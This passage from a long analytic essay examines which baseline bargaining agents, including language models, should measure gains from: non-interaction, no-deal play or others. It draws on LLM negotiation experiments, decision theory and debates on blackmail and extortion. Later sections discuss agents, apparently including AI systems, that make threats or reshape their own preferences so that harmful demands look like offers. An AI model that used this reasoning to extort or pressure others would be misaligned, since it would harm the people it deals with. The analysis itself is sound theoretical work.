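When the agents can pay each other, the Nash solution implies that raising one side's no-deal payoff by 2 raises its final payoff by 1 and lowers the other side's by 1. A direct test would vary only the no-deal payoffs. Three recent bargaining experiments with language models instead define every agent's no-deal payoff as zero, though in one of them the prices that determine that zero point vary.

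In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over groceries, with 320 negotiations per model. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum. One can think of these limits as the prices available to them on the open market. When both sides knew both limits, the average price was close to the midpoint, as the Nash solution predicts. The average deviation was at most about 7 percent of the surplus, and practically zero for GPT-5.5.

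The average deviation from the midpoint can't establish that the models respond correctly to their fallbacks, even though the limits changed from one negotiation to the next. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00. Two agents that ignored both limits and always traded at $2.10 would never make a loss, and their average deviation from the midpoint would also be zero. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether the price rises by 50 cents when either limit rises by a dollar.

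What the models knew had a large effect on how they split the surplus, even though the payoff from no deal stayed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the buyer got 70 percent of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits, and 32 percent when only the buyer did. Game theory predicts instead that the better-informed side will do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moved towards ambitious opening offers from a counterpart that didn't know how ambitious they were.

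*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, in which no-deal payoffs were not even a reliable lower limit on what the models accepted. In some scenarios, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so at least one side had to lose from any deal, yet the models sometimes made one. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such failures to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. An agent that accepts less than it would get by walking away is not treating its no-deal payoff as a disagreement point in Nash's sense, whichever baseline its designer intended.

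In the third experiment, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave groups of three players coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Players who made no trades kept their original chips. Players were paid the increase in the value of their chips. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the greatest possible gain and groups of language models achieved 62 percent. The models made more generous proposals, which other models usually accepted, while people's proposals were closer to an even split and were refused more often.

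These experiments can't show which baseline the models bargain from, because a player can refuse to trade but can't take the other's rice or destroy its chips. That makes the main candidate baselines the same, as they were under Nash's assumption in 1950. An experiment with the moves in the running example would distinguish them, because A would pay 6 for B's help if the models bargained from Leave alone and 8 if they bargained from Grab.

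### Non-interaction as a point to coordinate on

The intuition could still be correct even if the sceptic is right about where it comes from. Spranca and colleagues call the pattern in their data a bias because they had already accepted philosophical arguments that the difference between acting and not acting is morally irrelevant. The students' ratings would be the same if those arguments were wrong. The intuition could also have been wrong even if every student had shared it. Spranca and colleagues allow that people might make better judgments overall by respecting the distinction, although they think this unlikely.

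Inaction can be defended as the baseline without relying on human psychology, starting from the earlier point that a shared baseline keeps the agents' demands compatible. Suppose A and B must each commit to a demand before they talk. Each chooses a baseline, divides the surplus above it equally, and insists on its share.

| | B measures from Leave alone | B measures from Grab |
|---|---|---|
| A measures from Leave alone | A gets 11, B gets 9 | Both demand 11, so there is no deal |
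| A measures from Grab | Both demand 9, and 2 units go unclaimed | A gets 9, B gets 11 |

A prefers that both use the Leave alone baseline and B prefers that both use Grab, but both prefer either one to no deal. Once they share a baseline, neither can do better by switching alone. They need a focal point, an option that each picks because it stands out and because each expects the other to notice it too. A focal point matters most for agents that can't negotiate about the baseline, such as the causally disconnected ones that Treutlein models.

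Non-interaction is a plausible focal point because most agents have nothing to do with most others. When two agents meet for the first time, they have not been interacting, and each knows from experience how well it was doing. To use Grab as the baseline, A would have to work out what B could take and whether B would take it. To use harm as the baseline, A would have to guess how far B would go. Every way B could ignore A leaves A with 6, whereas different ways of interfering would leave A with different amounts. None of this depends on a human reluctance to act, so an artificial agent might reach the same conclusion.

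However, this works only if the agents mean the same thing by non-interaction. Here, the two tests from the 2010 exchange gave (6, 4) if the other agent disappears and (3, 5) if it stays but has different goals. If A uses the disappearance test and B uses the other, both can sincerely claim to be measuring from non-interaction. Each will then demand 11, and there will be no deal.

The argument also depends on the agents' history. If B has been grabbing from A for years, the status quo is Grab, and both know what it is worth to them. In a population where raiding is normal, agents could coordinate on Grab just as well, and an agent that insisted on Leave alone would lose deals. Coordination gives an agent a reason to use the baseline it expects others to use. Between strangers that will often be non-interaction, but where others expect a different baseline, coordination gives the agent no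 reason to use non-interaction.

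## Whether a formal decision problem singles out inaction

The sceptic in the 2010 exchange also made a claim that doesn't depend on human psychology. They saw nothing in a formal decision problem that distinguishes non-interaction from all the other counterfactuals. This is true in at least one clear sense, which we can see by writing the running example the way game theorists do.

### The relabelling argument

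In the standard definition, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and the payoffs from each combination of actions. The actions need no names, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) just number them in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*. If B's moves have only numbers and no descriptions, the same payoffs fit more than one story. In the workshop story below, B is a craftsman who works next door to A.

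| Move | Payoffs to A and B | Original story | Workshop story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4) | B leaves A alone | B fits a filter to its chimney |
| 2 | (3, 5) | B grabs from A | B works as usual, and smoke drifts over A's garden |
| 3 | (0, 3) | B harms A | B turns the chimney towards A's house |
| 4 | (17, 3) | B helps A | B pipes waste heat into A's greenhouse |

B ignores A by playing move 1 in the original story and move 2 in the workshop story, where move 1 is a favour that lowers B's payoff by 1. The two stories have the same payoff table, so a rule that uses only actions and payoffs must pick the same move in both and will be wrong about at least one. No such rule can therefore find the non-interaction baseline, and anyone who wants to use it needs information from outside the payoff table.

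B is ignoring A in the workshop despite the smoke, because B isn't trying to influence, threaten or cooperate with anybody. Someone who objects that the smoke is a kind of interference needs a view about who has a right to the air, and the table doesn't contain that either.

The argument still allows a rule to distinguish B's moves, for example by picking out move 1 as "the move that gives B its second-highest payoff". But that description has nothing to do with ignoring anyone, and in the workshop it picks out the filter.

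The argument also doesn't show that rational agents should disregard everything outside the payoff table. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a colour. They get 12 each if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 each if they match on red, and nothing if their colours differ. The payoffs don't distinguish yellow, blue and green from one another. Players with no other shared way to tell those three apart would match only a third of the time if they picked among them at random, for an average of 4, so they do better to settle for red. A signal that both could see would let them earn 12 each, 2 more than they can get with only the payoffs to go on.

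John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten required that the solution of a game not depend on arbitrary labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, contrast this requirement with approaches that use what the options mean, as two friends do when they lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. The requirement rules out a baseline that depends on whether Leave alone comes first or fourth in the list. But "leaves A alone" describes what B does, and the requirement doesn't show that such facts are irrelevant to bargaining.

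### The disagreement point is extra information already

The defender has a good reply to the relabelling argument. If needing outside information disqualified a baseline, it would also disqualify Nash's disagreement point, which the modeller has to supply. In the trade between Bill and Jack, the modeller has to specify that Bill owns the whip and Jack owns the pen.

Some rival baselines do have the advantage of being calculable from the table. No-deal play gives (3, 5), and the minmax values are (0, 5). But being able to compute a pair of payoffs is not a reason to bargain from it, and since these two pairs differ, something outside the table has to decide between them too.

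The defender should concede that computability has a practical benefit. Two agents who agree on the payoffs will calculate the same minmax values, but each can describe its own conduct however suits it. For example, B will call the smoke business as usual, while A will call it an attack on the garden.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had to choose a disagreement point in a setting where no negotiation takes place at all. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the bargainers are moral theories. Someone who is unsure which theory is true imagines that the theories negotiate over what to do, with more influence for the more probable ones. Because the bargaining is a metaphor, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something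 to choose, and the test is whether the resulting recommendations are satisfactory. They list these candidates:

- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest payoff it could get from any available option, or from any option on the Pareto frontier, which leaves out options that are worse for one theory and no better for any other.
- The random dictator point is the expected result of a lottery in which each theory wins with a probability equal to the person's confidence in it, and the winner picks its favourite option.
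- An exogenous point is one that the payoffs of the options don't determine. Their examples are doing nothing and doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

So they classify inaction as the relabelling argument does, but they don't treat this as a defect. One of their examples even shows a formal advantage. A grant-maker has four applications to choose from and is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

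| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Cash is better than the migraine research on both theories, but including the research can still change the decision. Suppose the grant-maker finds the two theories equally likely and calculates the anti-utopia point from all the applications. Without the migraine research, that point is (10, 0), and eradicating the disease has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45. With the migraine research, the point falls to (−50, 0). Cash then has the largest product, 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication.

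Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that a dominated option shouldn't matter in this way, and they see this as a reason to take the worst payoffs only from the Pareto frontier. Using inaction as the baseline would also solve the problem. If turning everyone down is worth 0 on both theories, eradication beats cash by 135 to 100 whether or not the fourth application arrives.

This is a merit that the sceptic didn't consider, but it belongs to any point that stays fixed when bad options appear. The random dictator point and the trimmed anti-utopia point both have it here, so it can't single out inaction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't settle on a candidate, and try to prove results that hold for all of them.

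### Four ways to ignore someone

Information from outside the table is only useful if it is definite enough to yield a pair of payoffs. "Each ignores the other" isn't, as the two tests in the 2010 exchange already suggested. It has at least four readings:

- **Absent.** Each agent gets what it would get if the other did not exist.
- **Inert.** Each gets what it would get if the other were present, with all its possessions, but did nothing.
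- **Unaware.** Both agents act, but neither knows that the other exists.
- **Unresponsive.** Both agents act and know about each other, but each believes that nothing it does will change what the other does.

The running example distinguishes some of these readings, and an example with an unowned resource distinguishes others. Suppose A and B live on either side of an unclaimed deposit of ore. Each can mine it or work elsewhere for 4. An agent that mines alone earns 10, but if both mine, they get in each other's way and earn 2 each. Together they can earn at most 14, with one mining and the other working elsewhere, and they can share the proceeds as they like.

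| Reading | Running example: baseline | Running example: deal | Ore deposit: baseline | Ore deposit: deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (6, 4) | (11, 9) | (10, 10) | None possible |
| Inert | (6, 5) | (10.5, 9.5) | (10, 10) | None possible |
| Unaware | (3, 5) | (9, 11) | (2, 2) | (7, 7) |
| Unresponsive | (3, 5) | (9, 11) | (10, 4), (4, 10) or (4, 4) | (10, 4), (4, 10) or (7, 7) |

In the running example, only absence gives the payoffs of Leave alone. If A is inert instead of absent, its goods are still there and A won't stop anyone from taking them, so B gets 5. If B is inert, it doesn't grab, so A gets 6. No move in the game produces the pair (6, 5), because A's 6 comes from a hypothetical world where B is switched off and B's 5 comes from another where A is switched off.

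An unaware B who comes across the goods will also take them, because it profits directly from doing so. So will a B who knows about A but thinks that A will pay nothing whatever happens. Such a B has no motive to harm A, since doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 and the threat is only worth making if A might respond. One test for telling threats from offers relies on this feature of unresponsive agents.

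Absence doesn't work as a baseline at the ore deposit. Each agent would have 10 if it were the only one there, so the baseline adds up to 20, but only 14 is available. Any deal would leave at least one agent below its baseline. Inertness gives the same result. But if the agents are unaware of each other, both turn up to mine, and they have a lot to gain from a deal.

The unresponsive reading doesn't determine a single baseline, because an agent that can't influence the other still needs to predict it. Each agent does best to mine if the other will stay away, and to work elsewhere if the other will mine. If both predict correctly, either one mines and the other doesn't, or both choose at random, each mining with probability 3/4 and earning 4 on average. The two agents are in identical positions, so a rule that uses only payoffs can't select (10, 4) over (4, 10). Tewolde and colleagues point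 out that in games of this kind, if each player looks for an uneven equilibrium and finds the one that suits it best, both end up with the worst outcome, which here means that both mine.

The absence test gives a sensible answer in the running example because it removes A's goods along with A. This assumes that the goods belong to A, but nobody has settled who owns the ore. The test therefore depends on an allocation of property, which may be why the philosopher David Gauthier's comparison with the other's absence is part of a theory of rights. "Ignoring each other" is easy to interpret where an allocation exists. For example, *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) discusses a version of moral bargaining in which each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources proportional to the person's confidence in it. Theories that ignored each other would each spend their own share.

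The unresponsive reading needs no property rights, and the payoff table determines it except for the choice between equilibria. But in the running example it leads to Grab, because each agent does what it would do for its own sake if no deal were available. So the reading that best survives the relabelling argument is no-deal play, one of the rivals the defender wanted to avoid.

Researchers who design AI systems have faced a similar choice between readings of "inaction". A side-effect penalty reduces an agent's reward according to how far it has moved the world from a baseline state, for example by breaking a vase while crossing a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that inaction could mean that nobody ever deployed the agent (absence) or that the agent followed a policy of doing nothing (inertness). They chose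 the second and assumed a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This baseline can still give odd results. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling it.

In later work, the designer still supplies the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a baseline policy that represents a default course of action, such as doing nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add to their model a separate set of probabilities for how the world develops if nobody deploys the agent, and they call performance detrimental if it falls below the value of that world. A designer can justify such a baseline by its purpose, which is to separate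 the agent's effects from everything else that happens, but two bargainers with opposed interests may have no common purpose that could justify one.

### What decision theories compare

The sceptic's remark was about decision theory, where the case against a privileged null option is strong. If B follows causal decision theory and expects no payment, Grab is worth 5 to B, Leave alone 4, and Harm and Help 3 each, so B grabs. Adding 100 to all four values would not change B's choice, because only the order and relative size of the differences matter. Leave alone is one of the four options, and the calculation does not use it as a baseline. The same is true for an evidential agent, and for an updateless one that compares policies instead of single moves.

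Unlike a theory of individual choice, the Nash solution needs a baseline, because it multiplies gains and a gain must be measured from something. The sceptic was therefore right about inaction, but decision theory alone does not make Grab or Harm the baseline either. It can predict what B will do if talks fail, which matters to anyone who thinks the disagreement point should be a prediction.

An updateless agent comes closest to giving non-interaction a role, since it evaluates its policy partly by how things go when nobody approaches it. Suppose B may threaten to harm A unless A pays 2, and will leave A alone if A does pay. B predicts A well, and makes the threat with a probability of 90 percent if A's policy is to pay and 10 percent if A's policy is to refuse. When A refuses, B carries out the threat. Suppose also that A keeps its goods in a safe, so that B can't grab them and A has 6 whenever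 B makes no threat. The two policies are then worth, on average:

- Pay: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2
- Refuse: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

With the safe, A should refuse, and most of the value of refusing comes from the case in which B never approaches. Without the safe, B grabs whenever it doesn't threaten, which leaves A with 3 in that case instead of 6. Paying is then worth 3.9 and refusing only 2.7, so A should pay. Updateless decision theory weights the case in which B never approaches by its probability and values it by what B would actually do, so it gives A no reason to pretend that B would have left it alone.

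Some philosophers would deny that this case matters once the threat has arrived. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, with no effect on future blackmailers. People who refuse to pay may be less likely to face blackmail, but Schwarz finds this irrelevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

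Schwarz criticizes functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which is closely related to updateless decision theory. An agent that follows the theory asks, for each act available to it, what would happen if the theory recommended that act. Since the theory is in effect a mathematical function with a fixed output, the agent must sometimes suppose that the function has an output it doesn't have. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would follow from such a supposition, though they acknowledge this as the main open question. Ordinary mathematical reasoning doesn't help, because every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood.

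One detail that Schwarz finds missing from functional decision theory is whether we can suppose that the theory gives a different answer to one problem while holding its answers to other problems fixed. This matters for the baseline. Let one problem be how B should bargain with A, and another be how B should act if it never meets A. If the answers can vary separately, B's conduct without A is a fixed baseline for measuring its offers. If they can't, then when B considers a tougher demand, it must also reconsider what it would have done on its own, so the baseline moves during the bargaining. Functional decision theory doesn't determine which case holds until someone specifies the counterfactuals. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible. But this leaves open what else that kind of agent does.

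A related problem is that when agents' choices are correlated, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the outcome without an agreement can depend on how the agents reason, even if the payoffs stay the same. In Schwarz's version, a woman and her clone get 5 years in prison each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If they follow causal decision theory, both confess, so an enforceable agreement to stay silent would save each of them 4 years. If they follow evidential decision theory, both stay silent without a deal and have nothing left to bargain about.

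It is hard to say whether the silent twins are ignoring each other. Neither tries to influence the other, but each stays silent because of what her choice indicates about her twin. Treutlein proposes the Nash equilibrium as a natural default for agents that cooperate without contact, because players would plausibly choose it if their choices were independent. But the choices of two copies of a program are dependent because the copies share code. Treating those choices as independent requires imagining that at least one copy runs different code or holds false beliefs about the other.

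Treutlein also doubts that such agents can form their beliefs about each other before they choose, because each is trying to work out what the other will conclude from the same kind of reasoning. An agent's own commitment may change what it should infer about the other. If so, the agents can't always fix the baseline before they decide how to bargain.

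## Whether refusing threats requires a baseline

A defender of the non-interaction baseline could accept that nothing in a payoff table singles it out and still argue that a sensible agent needs it. Agents that refuse threats and accept trades seem to do well, but to do this they have to tell the two apart. If the only way to do so is to compare each proposal with the outcome in which the agents ignore each other, then every agent that refuses threats already relies on that outcome.

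### Where the default lies

Ten months after the original exchange, Vladimir Nesov (2010) asked in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* what “blackmail” means in the advice not to respond to it. In blackmail as people ordinarily understand it, another agent gives you two options. Both are worse for you than the default, and one is better for the other agent. In ordinary bargaining you may face the same two options, and the only difference is that the default, which is not one of your options, is worse for you than either.

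Suppose B demands 2 from A and will harm A if it refuses. If A complies, B leaves it alone and A ends up with 4. If A refuses, it ends up with 0. The demand is blackmail if A would have had 6 if B had made no demand. But if B would instead have taken resources from A, leaving it with 3, then A does better than that by complying and worse by refusing, so the proposal is neither simply blackmail nor simply an offer.

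*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a later post on the same subject, gives more exact conditions. An extorter can let the default happen or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it. Four things must be true:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
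- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

B's demand meets all four conditions if the default is Leave alone, but it fails the second if the default is Grab, because A would rather pay 2 than lose 3.

Nesov remarked that without some distinction of this kind, "abstaining from doing harm looks exactly like doing good", and everyone who doesn't blow up your car has given you a present. But once B has made its demand, A knows that the default has not happened. Nesov compared the default with a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity, gives you $1,000. Neither is real, so it is unclear why you should measure your options from one and not the other.

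Nesov's question about what makes one counterfactual relevant and another irrelevant is harder to answer than the earlier objection that the other agent has not disappeared. A commenter answered that if you had convincingly committed to refuse, the blackmailer might have left you alone, whereas no commitment of yours would have brought the deity into existence. Nesov then stipulated that the blackmailer's decision follows from a fixed process, so it is logically impossible for the blackmailer to leave you alone, even if you can't prove this. That raises Schwarz's problem of how to reason from a self-contradictory supposition. Still, the commenter had found a relevant difference, since only one of the two counterfactual worlds depends on your policy.

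Nesov proposed that "blackmail" describes how it feels when your mind suggests that you should not cooperate, rather than a property of the decision problem. On this hypothesis, the suggestion is the answer to a difficult problem, and you can't inspect the reasoning that produced it. "Don't respond to blackmail" then means "refuse when you already have the intuition that you should refuse", which doesn't help an artificial agent that lacks the intuition. The hypothesis may well be true of people, but their verdicts could still follow a rule they can't state, just as people could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones long before anyone wrote a grammar.

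Nesov also tentatively suggested a formal rule, while admitting to not seeing it clearly. An agent spends some of its resources on things it wants for their own sake and some instrumentally, as a means to something else. The default might be the outcome with less instrumental spending. A commenter similarly suggested that the default is special because any other course requires the other person to spend time, money or effort.

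This would explain why not bombing your car and not giving you food are both defaults. But if B farms for its living, farming is instrumental spending too, and B does not stop farming when it leaves A alone. Measuring effort also fails if B has already set up an automatic grab, because B would have to make an effort to cancel it. Another participant replied that the costs must be opportunity costs, meaning what an agent gives up by not taking its best alternative. Leaving A alone then costs B 1, because B could have grabbed. The participant also pointed out that someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 not to blow up yours is blackmailing you, even though carrying out the threat costs this person nothing.

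### What B would do if A could not respond

Another commenter proposed defining the default as what the other player would do if it did not think you could respond to incentives. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats succeed, mentions a similar definition, in which the default is what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility.

This unresponsive-agent test avoids much of Nesov's difficulty. We change one input to B's reasoning, B's belief about A, and see what the same reasoning then leads B to choose. We don't have to suppose that B's reasoning leads to a conclusion it doesn't lead to.

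In the running example, B grabs and has no reason to harm A, as in the unresponsive reading of "ignoring each other", so the test gives A a default payoff of 3. The table compares this default with Leave alone.

| B's proposal | A complies | A refuses | Measured from Leave alone (6) | Measured by the test (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 2, or B harms A | 4 | 0 | −2 or −6: a threat | +1 or −3: an offer and a threat |
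| A pays 2, or B grabs | 4 | 3 | −2 or −3: a threat | +1 or 0: an offer |
| A pays 8 for help, or B grabs | 9 | 3 | +3 or −3: an offer and a threat | +6 or 0: an offer |

The test therefore selects no-deal play as the baseline. If B is a thief who asks A for 2 to stay away, B is making an offer, because the payment leaves both of them 1 better off than the theft would. This is unwelcome to anyone who wanted the test to protect A's property, but a reputation for refusing can only discourage B from doing things whose sole purpose is to make A pay, and B wants the goods anyway.

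The test matches people's reactions in some cases. One commenter noted that people resent it when a firm deliberately makes a cheap product worse. Nineteenth-century railways put uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would buy second-class tickets, and software firms disable features until the customer pays. If we measure from the firm's absence, even the worst bench is an offer, since without the railway there would be no train. But a railway that expected passengers never to change class would have had no reason to make the benches uncomfortable on purpose. The test therefore treats the bad bench as a threat, which fits the resentment. It doesn't fit how people commonly feel about the thief, though, so it can't be the unstated rule behind all our judgments.

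Someone objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not a well-defined agent, since it is unclear whether it responds to a random number generator, or to pie. The ambiguity makes no difference in the running example, because B would grab whether A always pays nothing or always pays 2, but it matters at the unclaimed ore deposit, where B's best move depends on whether it expects A to mine. The test yields a default only after someone specifies what the unresponsive agent does.

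### Which approaches an agent wants to encourage

Another participant tried to do without a baseline. Paying blackmailers leads them to spend more on digging up your secrets or kidnapping your family, while buying from traders leads them to spend more on stocking things you want. On this account, your response should depend on which kind of approach you want to encourage in advance. A similar argument in a related discussion is that you are worse off if others expect you to pay extorters, but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners.

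The account does not need a concept such as "minding one's own business", but to apply it, A has to know how B treats an agent it expects to refuse. Suppose B predicts A perfectly and considers demanding a payment of p under threat of Harm. If B expects A to pay, A ends up with 6 − p. If B expects A to refuse, B grabs instead, and A ends up with 3. A therefore gains from a reputation for refusing only if p is more than 3, while B prefers the payment to grabbing only if p is more than 1. So A should welcome a demand for 2, even under threat of Harm, because paying leaves A with 4, and B would otherwise grab and leave A with 3.

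If A keeps its goods in a safe, as in the earlier example, a refuser ends up with 6 and A should refuse every demand. This again involves a comparison with never being approached, but the comparison is based on a forecast of what B would do to a refuser, not on A being left alone. Under that forecast, A ends up with 6 if it has a safe and 3 if it doesn't.

The commenter's own analogy contains the same comparison. An addict would most like never to have become addicted. Failing that, the addict would rather take the drug than abstain, but taking it causes addiction in the next period. An urge to abstain can therefore be useful even though abstaining is the worst option at the time. The commenter pointed out that the urge would be useless if the addict ranked never having been addicted last. Never having been addicted corresponds to never being approached, so its place in the ranking serves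 the purpose that the default was supposed to serve.

Refusing also has to affect B's decision. Another commenter noted that blackmailers could adopt a policy of ignoring whether their targets will pay. Suppose the targets all have safes, and B gets 4 from leaving a target alone, 6 from threatening one who pays, and 3 from threatening one who refuses and having to harm them. Threatening everyone gets B more on average than threatening nobody if more than a third of the targets pay. A single target who refuses such a B goes from 4 to 0 without preventing any threats.

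An audience can have a similar effect. Suppose B deals with twenty agents that have no safes, and harming one refuser would persuade the other nineteen to pay 2 each. Harming the refuser instead of grabbing loses B 2, but B gains 19 because it gets 6 instead of 5 from each of the others. A refuser should now expect 0, so A would do better to pay 5 than to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good. Most agents benefit if refusal is normal in a population, but each would prefer that the others take the losses needed to make it normal.

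The encouragement account's definition of extortion includes people whom nobody would call extorters. In one proposed counterexample, two people share a flat and one has been doing all the chores. That person threatens to stop unless the other does half. The idle flatmate would have been better off with a reputation for never doing chores, so the ultimatum counts as extortion under this account. By the same reasoning, anyone who would scream and kick if a thief snatched their bag is extorting nearby thieves into not stealing it.

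The advice to the thief is correct to the extent that thieves do gain from a reputation for being hard to deter. The account can be used to work out which reputation would benefit each agent, and the answer may be the same for two opponents. One participant thought the owner differs from the thief in having a right to the bag. Whether the owner has that right is a question for theories of entitlement.

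Nesov later proposed a definition with the same symmetry, under which you are being blackmailed when the right policy is to accept a loss in your actual situation to make that situation less probable. Another participant objected that this also describes a nuclear blackmailer, who commits to a launch that would ruin both sides so that the situation calling for it never arises. Nesov replied that the blackmailer, unlike the victim, could have chosen not to blackmail. This is a real difference, but it depends on comparison with the alternative in which neither party approaches the other.

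### A drowning child and a strike

Suppose a child is drowning in a pond, and a bystander will pull the child out only for $1,000. This seemed like blackmail to one commenter, although the child would be no better off if the bystander were absent.

Under the unresponsive-agent test, whether the bystander's demand for payment is a threat or an offer depends on who the bystander is. A decent person who thought no payment was possible would save the child anyway, so their demand is a threat to withhold that rescue. A paperclip maximiser would walk past, so its demand is an offer. The encouragement account gives the same result, because you want decent people to expect no payment and indifferent ones to expect it. A parent at the pond could use this advice, but it is perverse as a moral classification because a more callous bystander has a better claim to the money. It also gives decent bystanders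 a reason to appear callous.

Another commenter took the rescue itself as the default, because the bystander ought to perform it. Many people would agree, but the default then depends on a prior view about duties. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If the baseline is what a pure egoist would do, such a law is technically extortion, since it threatens the egoist with harm for doing nothing. Most people still have reason to support it because they gain from living under it. The paper suggests that we approve of threats when the average person benefits from the practice of making them. This is a different test from whether the particular target is better or worse off than some baseline.

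A firefighters' strike divides opinion in another way, because the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. By the unresponsive-agent test the strike is a threat, because the firefighters would gain nothing from it if they thought the city would never change its offer. If the city thought the firefighters would turn up whatever it paid, it would pay them almost nothing, and compared with that even a very low wage is generous. The test therefore favours the city, but only because we have assumed that the firefighters would work for nothing. If we assume instead that they never turn up, the city's default is to hire somebody else.

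One participant suggested treating compromise by both sides as the default. If neither compromises, both end up below the default, and each is blackmailing the other. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a similar pay dispute in which the union's default is the firm's long-standing policy of decent pay. Management replies that the default is a profitable firm, and that pay should fall because the industry is in decline. According to the post, picking a default matters more than picking exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. This may be true of the damage from a strike, which any shared default would help to avoid. But the default also affects the wage, which is what the two sides are arguing about.

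### Preferences acquired for the purpose

The unresponsive-agent test can be exploited, as its proposer immediately noticed. If others refuse threats but accept offers, an agent has an incentive to make itself sadistic, so that its threats look like offers.

Suppose B changes its preferences so that harming A is worth 6 to it instead of 3. B would now harm A even if A could not respond, so without a deal B plays Harm and the payoffs are (0, 6). The best total is still 20, but the Nash solution is now (7, 13) instead of (9, 11), and A pays 10 instead of 8 for B's help. If the deal goes through, B harms no one and gains 2 by its original preferences. But if the deal fails for any reason, B will carry out the harm and will not regard it as a loss.

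The proposer answered by applying the test one step earlier. If B had not thought that A could respond to incentives, B would not have changed its preferences, so the default goes back to (3, 5). This treats the change as manipulation, even though B's new desire is sincere. The case also resembles the earlier worry about an AI that chose long ago to enjoy something in order to have better material for blackmail.

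This answer works when B chose its preferences, but it is less clear what to do when nobody chose them. *Extortion and trade negotiations* includes the case of a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and asks them for money to suppress the pictures. The photographer may have waited where such couples meet in order to extort them, or the couple may have happened to be in the background of a picture. In the most awkward version, no photographer goes to these places deliberately, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit, so they change jobs. The photographers who remain have innocent motives, but they are there because couples pay. Similarly, B could be spiteful because spiteful agents collected more money and made more copies of themselves.

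If we change only what B believes about A, a B with inherited spite still harms A, so its demand counts as an offer. To classify it as a threat, we would have to imagine a whole history in which victims never paid. The encouragement account handles this case better because it doesn't depend on motives. If paying makes spiteful agents more common, A has a reason not to pay, whether or not any of those agents planned it. But A has this reason only if it cares about the later encounters that its refusal would prevent. If A meets a single spiteful B and its choice affects nobody else, it can only lose by refusing.

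### When both sides refuse

An agent may see a threat in a proposal that the other side regards as fair. In the earlier case, A measures from Leave alone and B from Grab, so each demands 11. A therefore insists on a price of 6 for B's help, and B insists on 8. If B holds firm, A gets 9 by giving way and 3 by refusing, while if A holds firm, B gets 9 by giving way and 5 by refusing. Each agent may feel threatened because both options give it less than it thinks it is due. But neither is being blackmailed in Nesov's sense, because giving way still leaves each better off than its own baseline.

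| | B insists on 8 | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 6 | No deal: (3, 5) | A pays 6: (11, 9) |
| A yields | A pays 8: (9, 11) | They settle on 7: (10, 10) |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each agent does best by insisting if the other yields, but both do badly if they both insist. A does better on average by insisting if it thinks B is more than 6/7 (about 86 percent) likely to yield. For B the threshold is 80 percent. If A is 90 percent sure that B will yield and B is 85 percent sure that A will, both insist and get (3, 5), although each made the best choice given its beliefs.

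Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that several popular reasons for expecting sophisticated agents to avoid conflict are weaker than they look. In hindsight, there is always some agreement that both sides would have preferred to conflict. But each agent chooses under uncertainty, and an agent with extreme preferences or confident beliefs may find the risk worth taking.

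DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining from collective action. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Programs that can read each other's code can do this by committing to cooperate if the other's code matches their own. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory can make that commitment. In Chicken, the agents disagree about which efficient outcome to reach, so the ability to commit can make things worse.

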